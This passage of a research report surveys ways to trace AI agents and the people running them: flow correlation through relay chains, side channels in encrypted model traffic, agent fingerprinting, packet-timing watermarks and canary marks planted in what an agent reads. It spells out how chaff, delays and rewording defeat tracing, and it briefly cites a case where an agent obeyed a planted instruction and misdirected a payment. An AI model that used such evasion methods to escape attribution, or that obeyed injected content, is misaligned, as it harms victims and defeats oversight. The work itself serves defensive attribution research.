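ESPRESSO learns from sets of three flows. One is the anchor, the second comes from the same chain as the anchor, and the third comes from a different chain. Training tries to reduce the quantity

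max(0, *d*(same) − *d*(different) + α)

where *d* is the distance between the anchor's embedding and that of the other flow, and α is a chosen margin. Suppose the distance is 0.4 to the matching flow and 0.6 to the unrelated one, and the margin is 0.5. The result is 0.3, so training adjusts the network to move the matching flow closer or the unrelated one further away. The result reaches zero once the unrelated flow is at least 0.5 further away than the matching one. ESPRESSO actually measures similarity rather than distance, which reverses the signs but not the idea. It trains on the hardest cases in each batch of examples, such as the unrelated flow that most resembles the anchor.

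A small second network then uses the similarity between the two flows at each point in time to classify them as belonging to the same chain or not.

ESPRESSO's advantage seems to come mostly from counting traffic by time interval and using the whole flow, and less from the transformer. DeepCoFFEA's older type of network came close to ESPRESSO on several kinds of traffic when Mathews and colleagues gave it the same kind of input. It did much worse on most of them when given whole flows described packet by packet.

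### Accuracy on five kinds of traffic

Mathews and colleagues simulated at least 10,000 chains for each of five kinds of traffic, with one to three relays in each chain. They used 9,000 chains for training and 1,000 for testing. The simulator sent data back and forth in bursts, with sizes and spacing copied from SSH traffic recorded at a hacking contest.

In some chains, the relays passed data on through SSH, and in others through SOCAT, a tool that forwards data over a plain connection. Other chains hid the data inside ICMP messages, which computers normally use to report network problems, or inside DNS queries, which they use to look up internet addresses. In mixed chains, each connection used one of these four methods, chosen at random.

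In host-mode, the easier test, ESPRESSO matched flows entering and leaving the same computer. In network-mode, it matched traffic leaving a computer with traffic crossing the network boundary, which may be several relays away. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at different limits on the FPR.

| Traffic | DeepCoFFEA, network-mode, 10⁻⁵ | ESPRESSO, network-mode, 10⁻³ | ESPRESSO, network-mode, 10⁻⁵ | ESPRESSO, host-mode, 10⁻⁵ |
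|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 0.020 | 0.992 | 0.710 | 0.918 |
| SOCAT | 0.346 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ICMP | 0.104 | 0.992 | 0.714 | 0.966 |
| DNS | 0.002 | 0.132 | 0.004 | 0.064 |
| Mixed | 0.034 | 0.748 | 0.174 | 0.790 |

ESPRESSO did far better than DeepCoFFEA on everything except DNS in network-mode, where both failed. But its accuracy depended heavily on the protocol and the FPR limit. With mixed protocols, it found three quarters of the real matches at an FPR of one in 1,000, but only about a sixth at one in 100,000. In their discussion, Mathews and colleagues give 0.790 as the network-mode result for mixed protocols, but in their results they list that number under host-mode. They also describe the ICMP result as perfect at the strictest limit, but the network-mode result there is 0.714.

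The researchers attribute the failure on DNS to the tunnelling tool, which checks for data on its own schedule instead of forwarding it as it arrives, so the timing of outgoing packets depends much less on the timing of incoming ones. When they removed every chain that used DNS anywhere and retrained an improved version of ESPRESSO, it found more than 95% of the matches in the remaining mixed chains at an FPR below 10⁻⁵.

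The improved version also learns to compare how each feature of a flow changes over time. It raised the TPR at 10⁻⁵ from 0.710 to 0.946 for SSH and from 0.174 to 0.413 for mixed protocols. The TPR for DNS remained at 0.004.

The DNS results also show that a method can have a high AUC and still miss nearly all matches at a strict limit. ESPRESSO's AUC on DNS was 0.959, higher than most of the scores in the 2020 tests, yet at the strictest limit it found only four of every thousand matches.

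Small differences at that limit may not mean much. A test of 1,000 chains that pairs each incoming flow with the outgoing flow of every other chain has just under a million non-matches, so a rate of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to about ten errors. Repeated measurements also differed, with the altered version of DeepCoFFEA finding 48% of SSH matches at 10⁻⁵ in one comparison and 35% in another.

### Recovering a whole chain

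Matching one pair of flows may reveal only part of the path. Mathews and colleagues therefore also counted how often ESPRESSO matched every pair in a chain.

| Traffic | FPR limit 10⁻³ | FPR limit 10⁻⁴ | FPR limit 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.938 |
| SOCAT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ICMP | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| DNS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.758 | 0.220 | 0 |

ESPRESSO recovered nearly all the chains that used a single protocol other than DNS. When chains mixed protocols, it recovered about three quarters at the loosest limit and none at the strictest. An attacker who uses several tools along the way, or whatever each computer has installed, would produce a mixed-protocol chain.

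The missed pairs tended to fall in the same chains. For SSH at the strictest limit, ESPRESSO matched 94.7% of pairs on average and recovered 93.8% of chains completely. If it had missed pairs at random, it would have recovered fewer chains completely. Some chains were probably hard to trace at every step, in which case adding monitors along the path might not help much.

A separate neural network estimated how many computers were in each direction without matching any flows. It was right 92% of the time for SSH, 79% for mixed protocols and 80% for DNS, where matching had failed. Mathews and colleagues propose using chain length as a sign of intent, because an administrator may have good reason to go through one relay but rarely through five or six. That is plausible, but their test chains had at most three relays, so they did not test the lengths they consider most suspicious. An estimate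 of length also does not identify any of the computers in the chain.

### Chaff and delay against ESPRESSO

Mathews and colleagues then disturbed the SSH traffic and measured network-mode accuracy again. They tried chaff alone and chaff combined with three patterns of delay, two of which they called light and one heavy. The results below are for an FPR of 10⁻⁵, with enough chaff to double the number of packets.

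| Disturbance | TPR |
|---|---|
| None | 0.710 |
| Chaff only | 0.496 |
| Chaff and light delays, first version | 0.168 |
| Chaff and light delays, second version | 0.054 |
| Chaff and heavy delays | 0.004 |

Chaff alone eliminated about a third of ESPRESSO's matches. Adding light delays eliminated most of the rest, and with heavy delays ESPRESSO did no better than it had on DNS. This is consistent with the theory, in which an intruder who can delay packets for longer needs less chaff to hide a flow. But the theory concerns the best possible detector, and ESPRESSO may fail well before that detector would.

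The results seem to conflict with those of 2020, when DeepCorr withstood delay well and chaff did more damage, but the two studies are hard to compare. The 2020 tests allowed an FPR of 0.4%, which is 400 times as high as 10⁻⁵, and the chaff and delays followed different patterns. ESPRESSO's short intervals may also make it more sensitive to delay, because even a small delay can move a packet from one interval to the next. Mathews and colleagues conclude that their method depends heavily on timing.

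They also applied the delays to recorded traffic. On a live connection, a late packet can hold up the reply and therefore the next command, so real delays might affect the two flows differently.

### False alarms at a busy gateway

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed why such strict limits are necessary. When intrusions are rare, the usefulness of an alarm depends mostly on the false positive rate. If *r* is the share of all pairs that really match, the share of alarms that are genuine is

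*r* × TPR / (*r* × TPR + (1 − *r*) × FPR)

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produced a million log entries a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. Even if a detector caught 70% of those entries and wrongly flagged just one in 100,000 of the others, only 58% of its alarms would be correct. He doubted that any detector could achieve such a low false positive rate while still catching most intrusions.

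The next table repeats the calculation for the gateway that Mathews and colleagues describe, using ESPRESSO's network-mode results. The gateway has a million pairs of connections an hour, of which ten are real. At an FPR of 1%, the table assumes that the detector finds all ten.

| FPR | False alarms an hour | Real SSH pairs found | Genuine share, SSH | Real mixed pairs found | Genuine share, mixed |
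|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% | 7.5 | 0.7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 9.6 | 9% | 4.6 | 4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 7.1 | 42% | 1.7 | 15% |

At a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, the detector raises about 17 alarms an hour for SSH, seven of them real, which a team of analysts could probably handle. For mixed protocols it raises about 12 an hour, fewer than two of them real, and misses the other eight relays. If the attacker used heavy delays, the gateway would find one real pair about every 25 hours, among about 250 false alarms.

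Larger networks make the problem worse. If a monitor sees *N* flows on each side and each has one partner, there are *N*² possible pairs but only *N* real matches. According to Oh and colleagues, even if a detector finds every real match, the chance that a reported match is correct is about 1 / (1 + *N* × FPR), where FPR is the false-positive rate. With 10,000 flows and an FPR of one in 10,000, that chance is one half. When they tested DeepCorr on 2,093 pairs of Tor flows, it found 81.7% of the matches at an FPR of 0.16%, but only 19.8% of the matches it reported were correct.

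In practice, many flows have no partner. In *InstantCoFFEA*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated what someone running about 1% of Tor's capacity would see in ten minutes. The observer recorded 13,889 flows on one side and 36,300 on the other, giving about 504 million possible pairs, of which only 352 were real. A false positive rate of 10⁻⁵ would produce about 5,000 false matches, so even if a detector found every real pair, more than nine in ten of the matches it reported would be false.

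Hong and colleagues measured the effect with a score that averages the share of correct matches over different levels of detection. DeepCoFFEA's score fell from 0.94 when every flow had a partner to 0.42 under the simulated conditions. Their own faster method fell from 0.96 to 0.53. They conclude that the rarity of real matches, rather than computing power, is now the main obstacle to matching flows on a large scale.

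Suppose instead that an investigator already has one suspicious connection and 1,000 candidates for the next one in the chain, one of them real. For mixed protocols, an FPR of 10⁻³ would give a 75% chance of finding the real one and about one false match, which the investigator could check by other means. An FPR of 10⁻⁵ would produce a false match in only about one search in a hundred, but would reduce the chance of finding the real one to 17%. The looser limit would often be more useful here, although it would be unusable at the gateway.

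### What the simulations left out

All these calculations assume that ESPRESSO's false positive rate would be the same on a real network, but Mathews and colleagues say it might well be higher. Every non-match in their training and test data came from another simulated attack chain, and the data included no web browsing, file transfer, video or database traffic. They consider this the most serious limitation of their work. They are particularly worried about ordinary SSH sessions, because their bursts may resemble an attacker's. Such sessions caused about half of DeepCorr's false alarms in 2020.

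If the real false-alarm rate were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, the gateway would have 100 false alarms an hour instead of ten, and the share of genuine alarms for SSH would fall from 42% to about 7%. The 2020 tests are more realistic in this respect because they used recordings from a commercial backbone, but they did not cover ESPRESSO.

Even the location of a server in a laboratory test can affect the results. The original tests of DeepCorr sent all traffic leaving Tor through one server in the United States, which added an Atlantic crossing to many connections. In *Trace Oddity*, Rimmer, Schnitzler and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests with several servers closer to the points where traffic left Tor. The timing was more realistic, and DeepCorr's performance was 7.95% lower on average.

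Mathews and colleagues also note that their simulated attackers never add or remove relays during an attack, and that the traffic does not change as an attack moves from exploration to theft. They compared ESPRESSO only with DeepCoFFEA and variants of it. Neither they nor Clausen and colleagues tested the packet-counting methods whose error rates Blum, He and others had proved, so the two studies do not show how those methods compare with neural networks on the same traffic.

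The 2020 study did not test relays that store data before forwarding it, as Clausen and colleagues note in the slides for their talk. This omission is especially relevant to chains of agents, because an agent that completes its share of a task before handing on the rest is more like such a relay than a live SSH connection. The closest case in the 2026 tests is probably the DNS tunnel, which also sends data on its own schedule, but even there the relays passed on the data they received without rewriting it.

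## What encrypted traffic between agents and models reveals

An observer who cannot match an agent's incoming messages to its outgoing ones may still learn something from the agent's calls to a language model. To decide each next step, an agent usually sends a request to a vendor's model and receives an answer. Researchers have tested how much an observer can infer from this traffic without decrypting it.

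### Why encryption leaves a pattern

Connections to model vendors normally use TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS hides the contents of a message but adds only a fixed number of bytes, so

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

An observer can also see when each packet travels and in which direction.

Language models expose more than most services because many of them stream their answers, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as it is ready so that users do not have to wait. Suppose each packet contains a constant 100 bytes in addition to the text, and a model streams the sentence "The account is closed." as five tokens. The packets would measure 103, 108, 103, 107 and 101 bytes, and an observer could subtract 100 from each to get the length of every token, including the space before each word. If the service sent the whole sentence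 at once, the observer would see one packet of 122 bytes and learn only that the text had 22 characters.

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) proves that some leakage is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. The proof assumes that different activities produce different traffic patterns, that the differences survive transmission, and that the observer records details such as packet length, timing and direction. The mutual information between the traffic and the activity, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is then greater than zero. The proof does not establish how much greater, so only experiments can show whether the leak is useful.

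### Recovering answers and topics

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, found that 11 of the 16 AI services they examined exposed token lengths. Lengths alone leave many possibilities, since a sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun can be completed in about 800,000 ways. The researchers therefore trained a language model to infer likely text from sequences of lengths, using the previous sentence and the assistant's usual style as guides.

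They tested the reconstruction method on 10,000 answers from GPT-4. For the opening of an answer, roughly its first sentence, the reconstruction captured the topic 54.5% of the time and came very close to the original 28.9% of the time. For whole answers, the figures were 38.0% and 5.5%. Openings are easier because assistants tend to begin with stock phrases. On traffic recorded from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the method captured the opening's topic between 17.7% and 53.0% of the time.

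The test for capturing a topic was also lenient. In one reconstruction counted as successful, alcohol could harm "sleep patterns", whereas in the original it could harm "liver function". In the misdirected payment case, an observer might have learned that the research agent was reporting bank details, but probably not which account number it gave, because account numbers with the same number of digits usually produce the same token lengths.

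In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect one topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted answers. They asked 28 models from major vendors 100 versions of a question about it, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. They then tested the classifiers on versions of the question held out of training.

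The main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, which is the true positive rate. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score for any model was 71.2%.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how well the classifier would work if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision when the classifier finds 5% to 20% of these conversations, but the test was too small to support that figure. For several models, the projected precision drops to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of them. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce that drop, so "100%" may mean only that no false alarm occurred in a sample of about that size. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections.

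### The padding that vendors have deployed

After Weiss and colleagues reported the leak, the internet company Cloudflare began adding random-length text to each token its AI service streamed. McDonald and Bar Or notified vendors of their own findings in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), explains that OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed response, and that Mistral does something similar. Some other vendors declined to act or never replied.

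Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending several tokens together, which hides each token's length. McDonald and Bar Or think the companies probably did this to reduce the number of messages rather than to protect privacy.

The table shows how three defences affected the classifiers' score on GPT-4o mini, where the defences worked less well than on most other models.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
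|---|---|---|
| Padding, as deployed by Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Grouping tokens, simulated | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Chaff, simulated | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Padding hides the length of each token but not the timing, and the total size of an answer still reveals some information. Chaff (dummy traffic) disguises both size and timing, but it typically doubles or triples traffic. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to be a practical threat. The test scores alone are not enough to judge whether this is right, because target conversations were far more common in the tests than they would be in real traffic.

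*SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and token grouping have made Weiss and colleagues' original attack ineffective under current conditions. But protection was still patchy in late 2025, when *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found only one with full defences. The researchers could still identify the topic of medical and legal conversations with about 90% accuracy. Only the largest vendors used padding, and most companies that build applications on other firms' models cannot change how the answers are streamed. Many agents are such applications, so their traffic may be exposed even when the model's vendor has a defence available.

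### Recognising an agent from the way it works

An agent that uses tools produces more varied traffic than a chatbot. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) recorded traffic between users and agents. When an agent generated an image, it sent a written description, paused, and then sent a large burst of data. A web search produced one burst for the search and another for the summary. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of traffic recorded on the user's side, also shows bursts near the start of each step in an agent's work.

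Zhang, Deng and colleagues built a system called AgentPrint that uses such patterns to identify which of 50 agents a user is talking to. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier labels 100 recordings as coming from a certain agent, 80 of those labels are correct, and the full collection contains 90 recordings of that agent. The classifier's precision is 0.80 (80/100), its recall is 0.89 (80/90), and its F1 score is 0.84. A classifier cannot get a high F1 score by labelling nearly everything as that agent, which would lower its precision, or by labelling only the most obvious cases, which would lower its recall.

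The score of 0.866 applies when every recording comes from one of the 50 known agents. When the researchers added unfamiliar agents, the median score stayed above 0.80. AgentPrint scored 0.924 when distinguishing only five types of behaviour. However, the researchers had written prompts to trigger each agent's special functions. They note that an email-writing agent answering a casual question about health would produce much less distinctive traffic.

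They also tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used. Their top three guesses, out of 12 occupational groups, included the correct one 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real participants. Three random guesses would include it about 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. A correct guess places a user in a broad occupational group but does not identify them.

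*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) finds that websites that agents visit can also distinguish one agent product from another by comparing the technical details their browsers send when opening a connection. One of the strongest signals, a preference for certain encryption methods, probably reflects the type of computer the agent runs on rather than the agent itself. This signal might change if the operator moved the agent to another cloud server, and a different agent on the old server might then show the original signal.

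The research that comes closest to recovering a prompt uses the addresses an agent visits. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 web domains to investigate a subject. From the network addresses and the times of the visits, they recovered over 73% of what they call the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. Limiting the range of sites or disguising the visits made the attack 29% less effective on average. In the payment case, a record of addresses and times could show that the research agent had contacted the server with the planted instruction, but not that the agent had read or obeyed the instruction.

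### Ten models and teams of agents

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested single models and agents that work together. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, producing 60,000 exchanges. They also had teams of two to five agents work on 150 tasks in ten categories, including coding, bargaining, contract analysis and clinical reasoning.

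Each team worked both in a star, where a central planner assigns the work and combines the results, and in a mesh, where every agent can communicate directly with every other. The observer saw the time, size and direction of packets between the agents and their model, but not network addresses or messages between agents. Tracing through relay hosts is almost the reverse, because it depends on the messages that pass from one host to the next.

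| What the observer had to identify | Random guessing | Accuracy in the detailed results | Accuracy in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, out of ten | 10% | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| Prompt category, out of six | 16.7% | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| Team's task category, out of ten | 10% | 85.3% (mesh), 86.0% (star) | up to 90.7% |

The paper's abstract reports higher accuracies than its detailed results, and the two also give different numbers of team runs (2,838 versus 3,970). The lower accuracies are easier to assess because the paper breaks them down by type of evidence.

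The most useful evidence for identifying a model was the pattern of bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction. Bursts alone gave an accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 66.5% for packet timing and 30.2% for the total volume and direction of traffic. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes 3.32 bits of information (log₂ 10), and burst sizes in the answers supplied an estimated 3.02 bits. The classifier could also distinguish two versions of the same model that differed only in their later training. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises the whole deployed system, including the software that delivers the answers. With 20 models, accuracy was still 92.2%.

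Prompt categories were harder to identify. The length of a request revealed some of them, since a request for a summary usually includes the text to summarise. The researchers therefore used only the answers, and tested the classifier on prompts that were not in its training data. The classifier most often confused programming with mathematics.

The classifier may be of little use for tracing harm if adversarial requests, one of the six categories, are rare. In the test, it found 71% of them, and about two thirds of the prompts it labelled as adversarial were labelled correctly. But every category was equally common in the test, and the results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of the other prompts. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be adversarial.

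For teams, the size of the bursts that agents sent to the model was among the strongest clues. The padding that vendors have deployed applies to streamed answers, so it would not hide the size of these requests. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all features based on packet size and data volume, accuracy fell to 54.0% for the mesh and 58.7% for the star. Timing alone therefore still reveals something about the task.

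An observer did not need to monitor the whole team. With traffic from one agent, accuracy was 66.5% for the mesh and 78.0% for the star, and with traffic from up to four agents it was 84.3% and 85.9%. Changing the arrangement between training and testing had a larger effect. A classifier was right 83.0% of the time when the arrangement stayed the same, but only 52.0% of the time when it was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other. An investigator who did not know how a team was organised would probably do worse than the main results suggest.

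The researchers tested two defences, and only against model identification. Rewording the prompts reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. The classifier had trained on undefended traffic, and an observer who trained on defended traffic might do better. The researchers did not test padding, token grouping or chaff, so the results do not show how well the vendors' current defences would conceal a team's task.

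The conditions favoured the observer in other ways. Although the paper is about cloud services, the researchers ran downloaded models on their own server. All the agents in the teams used the same small model, and every recording belonged to a category the classifier already knew. The researchers also assumed that the observer could tell where each piece of work began and ended and which agents' traffic belonged to it. In a real delegation chain, working out which agents were working together is a large part of the problem.

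### A kind of agent and a particular agent

These methods identify a model, a topic, a product or a type of task, and many people may be using the same one at the same time. If 1,000 firms rent the assistant that misdirected the bookkeeper's payment, a classifier that recognised it perfectly would still leave 1,000 firms to investigate. Researchers usually train these classifiers by giving every recording of an agent the same label, which encourages the classifier to ignore differences between users.

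An investigator usually knows what happened and wants to find out who was behind it. In these studies, the observer already has a particular user's or team's traffic and tries to work out what it was for. None of the results links a harmful outcome to a particular running copy of an agent, the exact prompt that caused it, or the account that paid for the model call. Even Jeong and colleagues' method recovers the substance of a prompt only for an agent whose traffic the observer has already recorded.

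Traffic could still help to shorten a list of suspects. Suppose one of 200 active teams of agents wrote a piece of malicious code. At the accuracy measured for the star arrangement, a classifier would have about an 86% chance of recognising that team's work as coding. If none of the other 199 teams were writing code, and the classifier's errors were spread evenly over the other nine categories, it would also mislabel about three of those teams as coding, leaving about four suspects. Other teams would probably be writing code too, which would make the list longer.

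In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) study how companies can find agents that employees use without approval. They explain that behaviour alone is a weak guide to identity because two different programs can behave identically. One program might send requests to a language model while its "behavioural twin" sends the same pattern of requests to an ordinary web service. Any detector that considers only behaviour must classify both the same way. In their tests, two simple rules based on running programs and their connections flagged every twin as an agent.

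They accept that a more sophisticated detector might tell such twins apart, for instance by recognising the pattern of a streamed answer. That pattern would not distinguish two copies of the same agent doing the same work for different principals, because both receive streamed answers.

Traffic evidence also takes a lot of work to collect. Canale and Soulis point out that someone has to record the traffic somewhere along its path and train a classifier for each agent and vendor. The result is only a probability and doesn't identify the program or the user. An approved application and an unapproved script that call the same vendor can look alike from the network, and an agent that runs its model on the same computer sends no model traffic over the network. Classifiers probably also need retraining, because Pouryousef and colleagues found that further training of a model can change its traffic.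 Traffic analysis also intrudes on privacy, because inferring the topics of conversations comes close to reading them.

An organisation that controls the computer can get more direct evidence. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows that checks which program holds a connection and which AI service is at the other end. A scan takes about 154 milliseconds, and the detector flagged none of the twins. But when a vendor shares its network addresses with unrelated services, the detector can identify the vendor only while the name the computer looked up is still cached, which in their tests was between one and five minutes. When an agent ran intermittently, only about one scan in three detected it.

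## Planting a mark and searching for it further along the chain

Traffic analysis relies on patterns that agents and networks happen to produce. A tracer who can alter what travels along a chain can also plant a distinctive mark and look for it further on. Network researchers have planted marks in the timing of packets. Chocron and colleagues plant them in the text an agent reads, which suits agents better because an agent passes that text to its model but need not preserve the timing of the packets that carried it.

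### Writing a mark into packet delays

A flow watermark can alter various features of a flow's packets, as Iacovazzi and Elovici explain in their survey, *Network Flow Watermarking*. Most designs alter timing, because encrypted routes such as Tor disguise packet sizes.

Wang and Reeves proposed such a watermark in 2003 and later described it in full in *Robust Correlation of Encrypted Attack Traffic through Stepping Stones by Flow Watermarking*. In their method, the victim's computer slightly delays some of the packets it sends back towards the attacker, which is possible because a login connection carries traffic both ways. It then sends the pattern of delays to monitors elsewhere on the network so they can look for it. An attacker who does not fully control the victim's computer never sees an unmarked copy of the traffic to compare with the marked one.

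The watermark is a string of binary digits, each stored in the gap between two packets. To read a digit, a monitor divides the gap by a fixed step and rounds to the nearest whole number. An odd result means 1 and an even result means 0. Suppose the step is 400 milliseconds and the gap is 900. To write a 1, the marker delays the second packet by 300 milliseconds, which makes the gap 1,200, or three steps. To write a 0, it has to delay the packet by 700 milliseconds, which makes the gap 1,600, or four steps. A gap of 800 would also give a 0, but the marker would have to send the packet before it arrived.

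Jitter of less than half a step cannot change the digit. To survive larger delays, Wang and Reeves store each digit in the average of *m* gaps, chosen at random from across the flow. An attacker's delays lengthen some of these gaps and shorten others, so they partly cancel out. If *s* is the step and σ is the standard deviation of the attacker's delays, the probability that a digit survives is roughly

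2Φ(*s*√*m* / (2√2 σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With delays spread evenly between zero and one second, a step of 0.4 seconds and 12 gaps per digit, the probability is 91%.

A 24-digit watermark would then survive intact only about 10% of the time. Accepting up to five wrong digits raises detection to 98%, but it also increases the risk of a false match. Each digit read from an unmarked flow is effectively a coin toss, so the chance that at most five of 24 are wrong is 0.33%. A monitor that checked 10,000 unmarked flows would wrongly report about 33. Accepting at most two wrong digits would reduce the false positive rate to about one in 56,000, but detection would fall to 63%.

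In experiments, Wang and Reeves needed fewer than 300 packets to detect almost every watermark despite random delays of up to one second, with a false positive rate below 0.35%. They also proved that if the flow is long enough, detection can approach 100% and false positives 0% for any bounded delays. Their proof does not assume Poisson traffic, as the packet-counting proofs do, but it does assume that nobody adds or drops packets and that the attacker does not know which packets carry the mark.

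The method is hard to apply in practice because the marker has to adjust an average before all the gaps in it have occurred. *Robust Network-Based Attack Attribution through Probabilistic Watermarking of Packet Flows* avoids this by choosing two groups of gaps, then lengthening one and shortening the other. The marker shortens a gap by delaying its first packet. A monitor reads the digit by checking which group has the longer average. With delays of up to two seconds, this version detected 99% of watermarks, compared with about 50% for the earlier one.

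### Chaff, removal and the limits of delay

In 2005, Peng, Ning and colleagues tested delays combined with chaff (dummy packets) on 91 recorded login sessions in *Active Timing-Based Correlation of Perturbed Traffic Flows with Chaff Packets*. The basic decoder detected almost nothing when chaff was present, because it finds the marked packets by their position in the flow and each dummy packet shifts the position of every later one.

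The researchers repaired the decoder by listing, for each original packet, every packet in the suspicious flow that could be its copy, given the maximum delay. The decoder then looks for the combination of packets that comes closest to the planted mark. The fastest version found every real match but also reported up to about half of the unrelated flows as matches. Versions that required packets to stay in order made fewer false matches. Adding chaff raised their detection rate because more packets gave the decoder more ways to find the mark, but it also raised the false positive rate because this included finding the mark in flows that had never carried it. Peng and colleagues add that the method may fail if a relay loses or merges packets, which is common on busy systems.

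An intruder may also be able to detect or remove a watermark. Wang and Reeves argued that someone who does not know the secret settings generally cannot erase a mark completely from a live connection. But *A Queueing-Stability Criterion for Causal IPD-QIM Network Flow Watermarking* (Cao, Cheng and Liu, 2026) reviews later work in which researchers detected marks, recovered their settings and removed them. In *DropWat*, Iacovazzi, Sarda and colleagues describe an invisible watermark as a goal nobody had yet achieved.

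Cao and colleagues also found a limit that applies even without an attacker. A marker can only delay packets, so delays can accumulate until the connection fails. Suppose every packet carries part of the mark and a queue has formed. Before sending the next packet, the marker adds a gap of either zero or half a step, depending on the digit, which averages a quarter of a step. The queue shrinks only if the average gap between arriving packets is longer than that, so the step must be less than four times the average arrival gap.

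Network jitter sets a lower limit on the step. To keep errors below 1%, Cao and colleagues' conservative formula requires a step about ten times the standard deviation of the jitter. If that standard deviation is 5 milliseconds, the step must be at least 52 milliseconds. But if packets arrive every 10 milliseconds on average, the step must also be below 40 milliseconds, so no step meets both conditions.

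This is a problem for marking messages between agents, because the packets in each message tend to leave in quick succession. A message that fills five packets is also far too short for a watermark that needs hundreds. Even in a long message, the mark could survive ordinary relays but probably wouldn't survive another agent, because an agent writes a new message instead of forwarding the old one.

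### Marking what an agent reads

Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as identifying an agent's operator. Their canary protocol solves the narrower problem of finding the vendor account that made the agent's model calls. They explain that watermarks in a model's output cannot do this, because they show at best which model wrote a text, and thousands of accounts may use the same model. To identify the account, a mark has to enter the agent and pass from there into the vendor's logs.

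The protocol involves five parties: the operator, the agent, the victim, the vendor and an authority. The authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acts for victims and has an authenticated relationship with the vendor.

The authority can communicate with the agent but sees only its outward actions, while the vendor sees only the agent's model calls and account. After an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, for example, the victim and the vendor investigated separately until their inquiries connected. The protocol lets the authority ask the vendor to look for a specific mark. It requires no help from the operator or the agent, but the vendor must be honest, still have the relevant logs, and not warn the operator.

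Chocron and colleagues call the first step injection. The authority lists properties that could plausibly occur in what the agent reads, secretly chooses *k* of them at random, and works them into the content. If the agent answers messages or telephone calls, the authority can contact it directly. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and plant the content there. This is easy if the agent keeps harassing the same person, but much harder if it favours a certain type of company. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the mark, so the search misses the agent but does not implicate anyone else.

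Next, the authority sends a request to every participating vendor, since it may not know which one the agent uses. The request contains the *k* planted properties, a threshold *m*, and a narrow time window around the moment the agent read the content. The authority knows this moment from the time of its own message, or from a trigger that fires when the agent opens a planted file. The window allows for queues and differences between clocks.

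The vendor then counts how many of the planted properties appear in the input of each session that was active in the window, and keeps the sessions with at least *m*. Requiring all *k* would miss sessions in which the agent's software had altered or dropped one. The narrow window reduces the work of searching, which depends on how many sessions were active at the time and not on the size of the whole log. It also leaves fewer unrelated sessions that could match by chance.

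Finally, the vendor returns a list of matching sessions, ranked by how many planted properties each contains. It can warn, slow down or suspend an account itself, or pass the results to the authority for further investigation. The vendor runs the search internally, so the authority does not see the contents of unrelated sessions.

### Exact strings and recognisable properties

The simplest mark is a lexical canary, a distinctive string such as an invented reference code in a support message. The vendor finds it by exact search, and one string is enough. When operators did not filter their agents' input, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put in a conversation and every random identifier in the web challenges they gave a hacking agent.

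Ordinary software can destroy such a string before the model sees it. A voice agent may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page or discard its hidden parts. In the web tests, each of the eight visible strings that survived best reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time, even when another language model extracted the page's content first. An operator who wants to avoid attribution can also have incoming text reworded, which destroys the string but keeps the meaning.

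A semantic canary is a mark carried by meaning, style or structure rather than exact words. It might be a caller's emotional state, a topic of conversation or the purpose of a web page. The vendor detects it by running a classifier on the session's text or the model's internal activity. Vendors already use similar classifiers to enforce safety rules.

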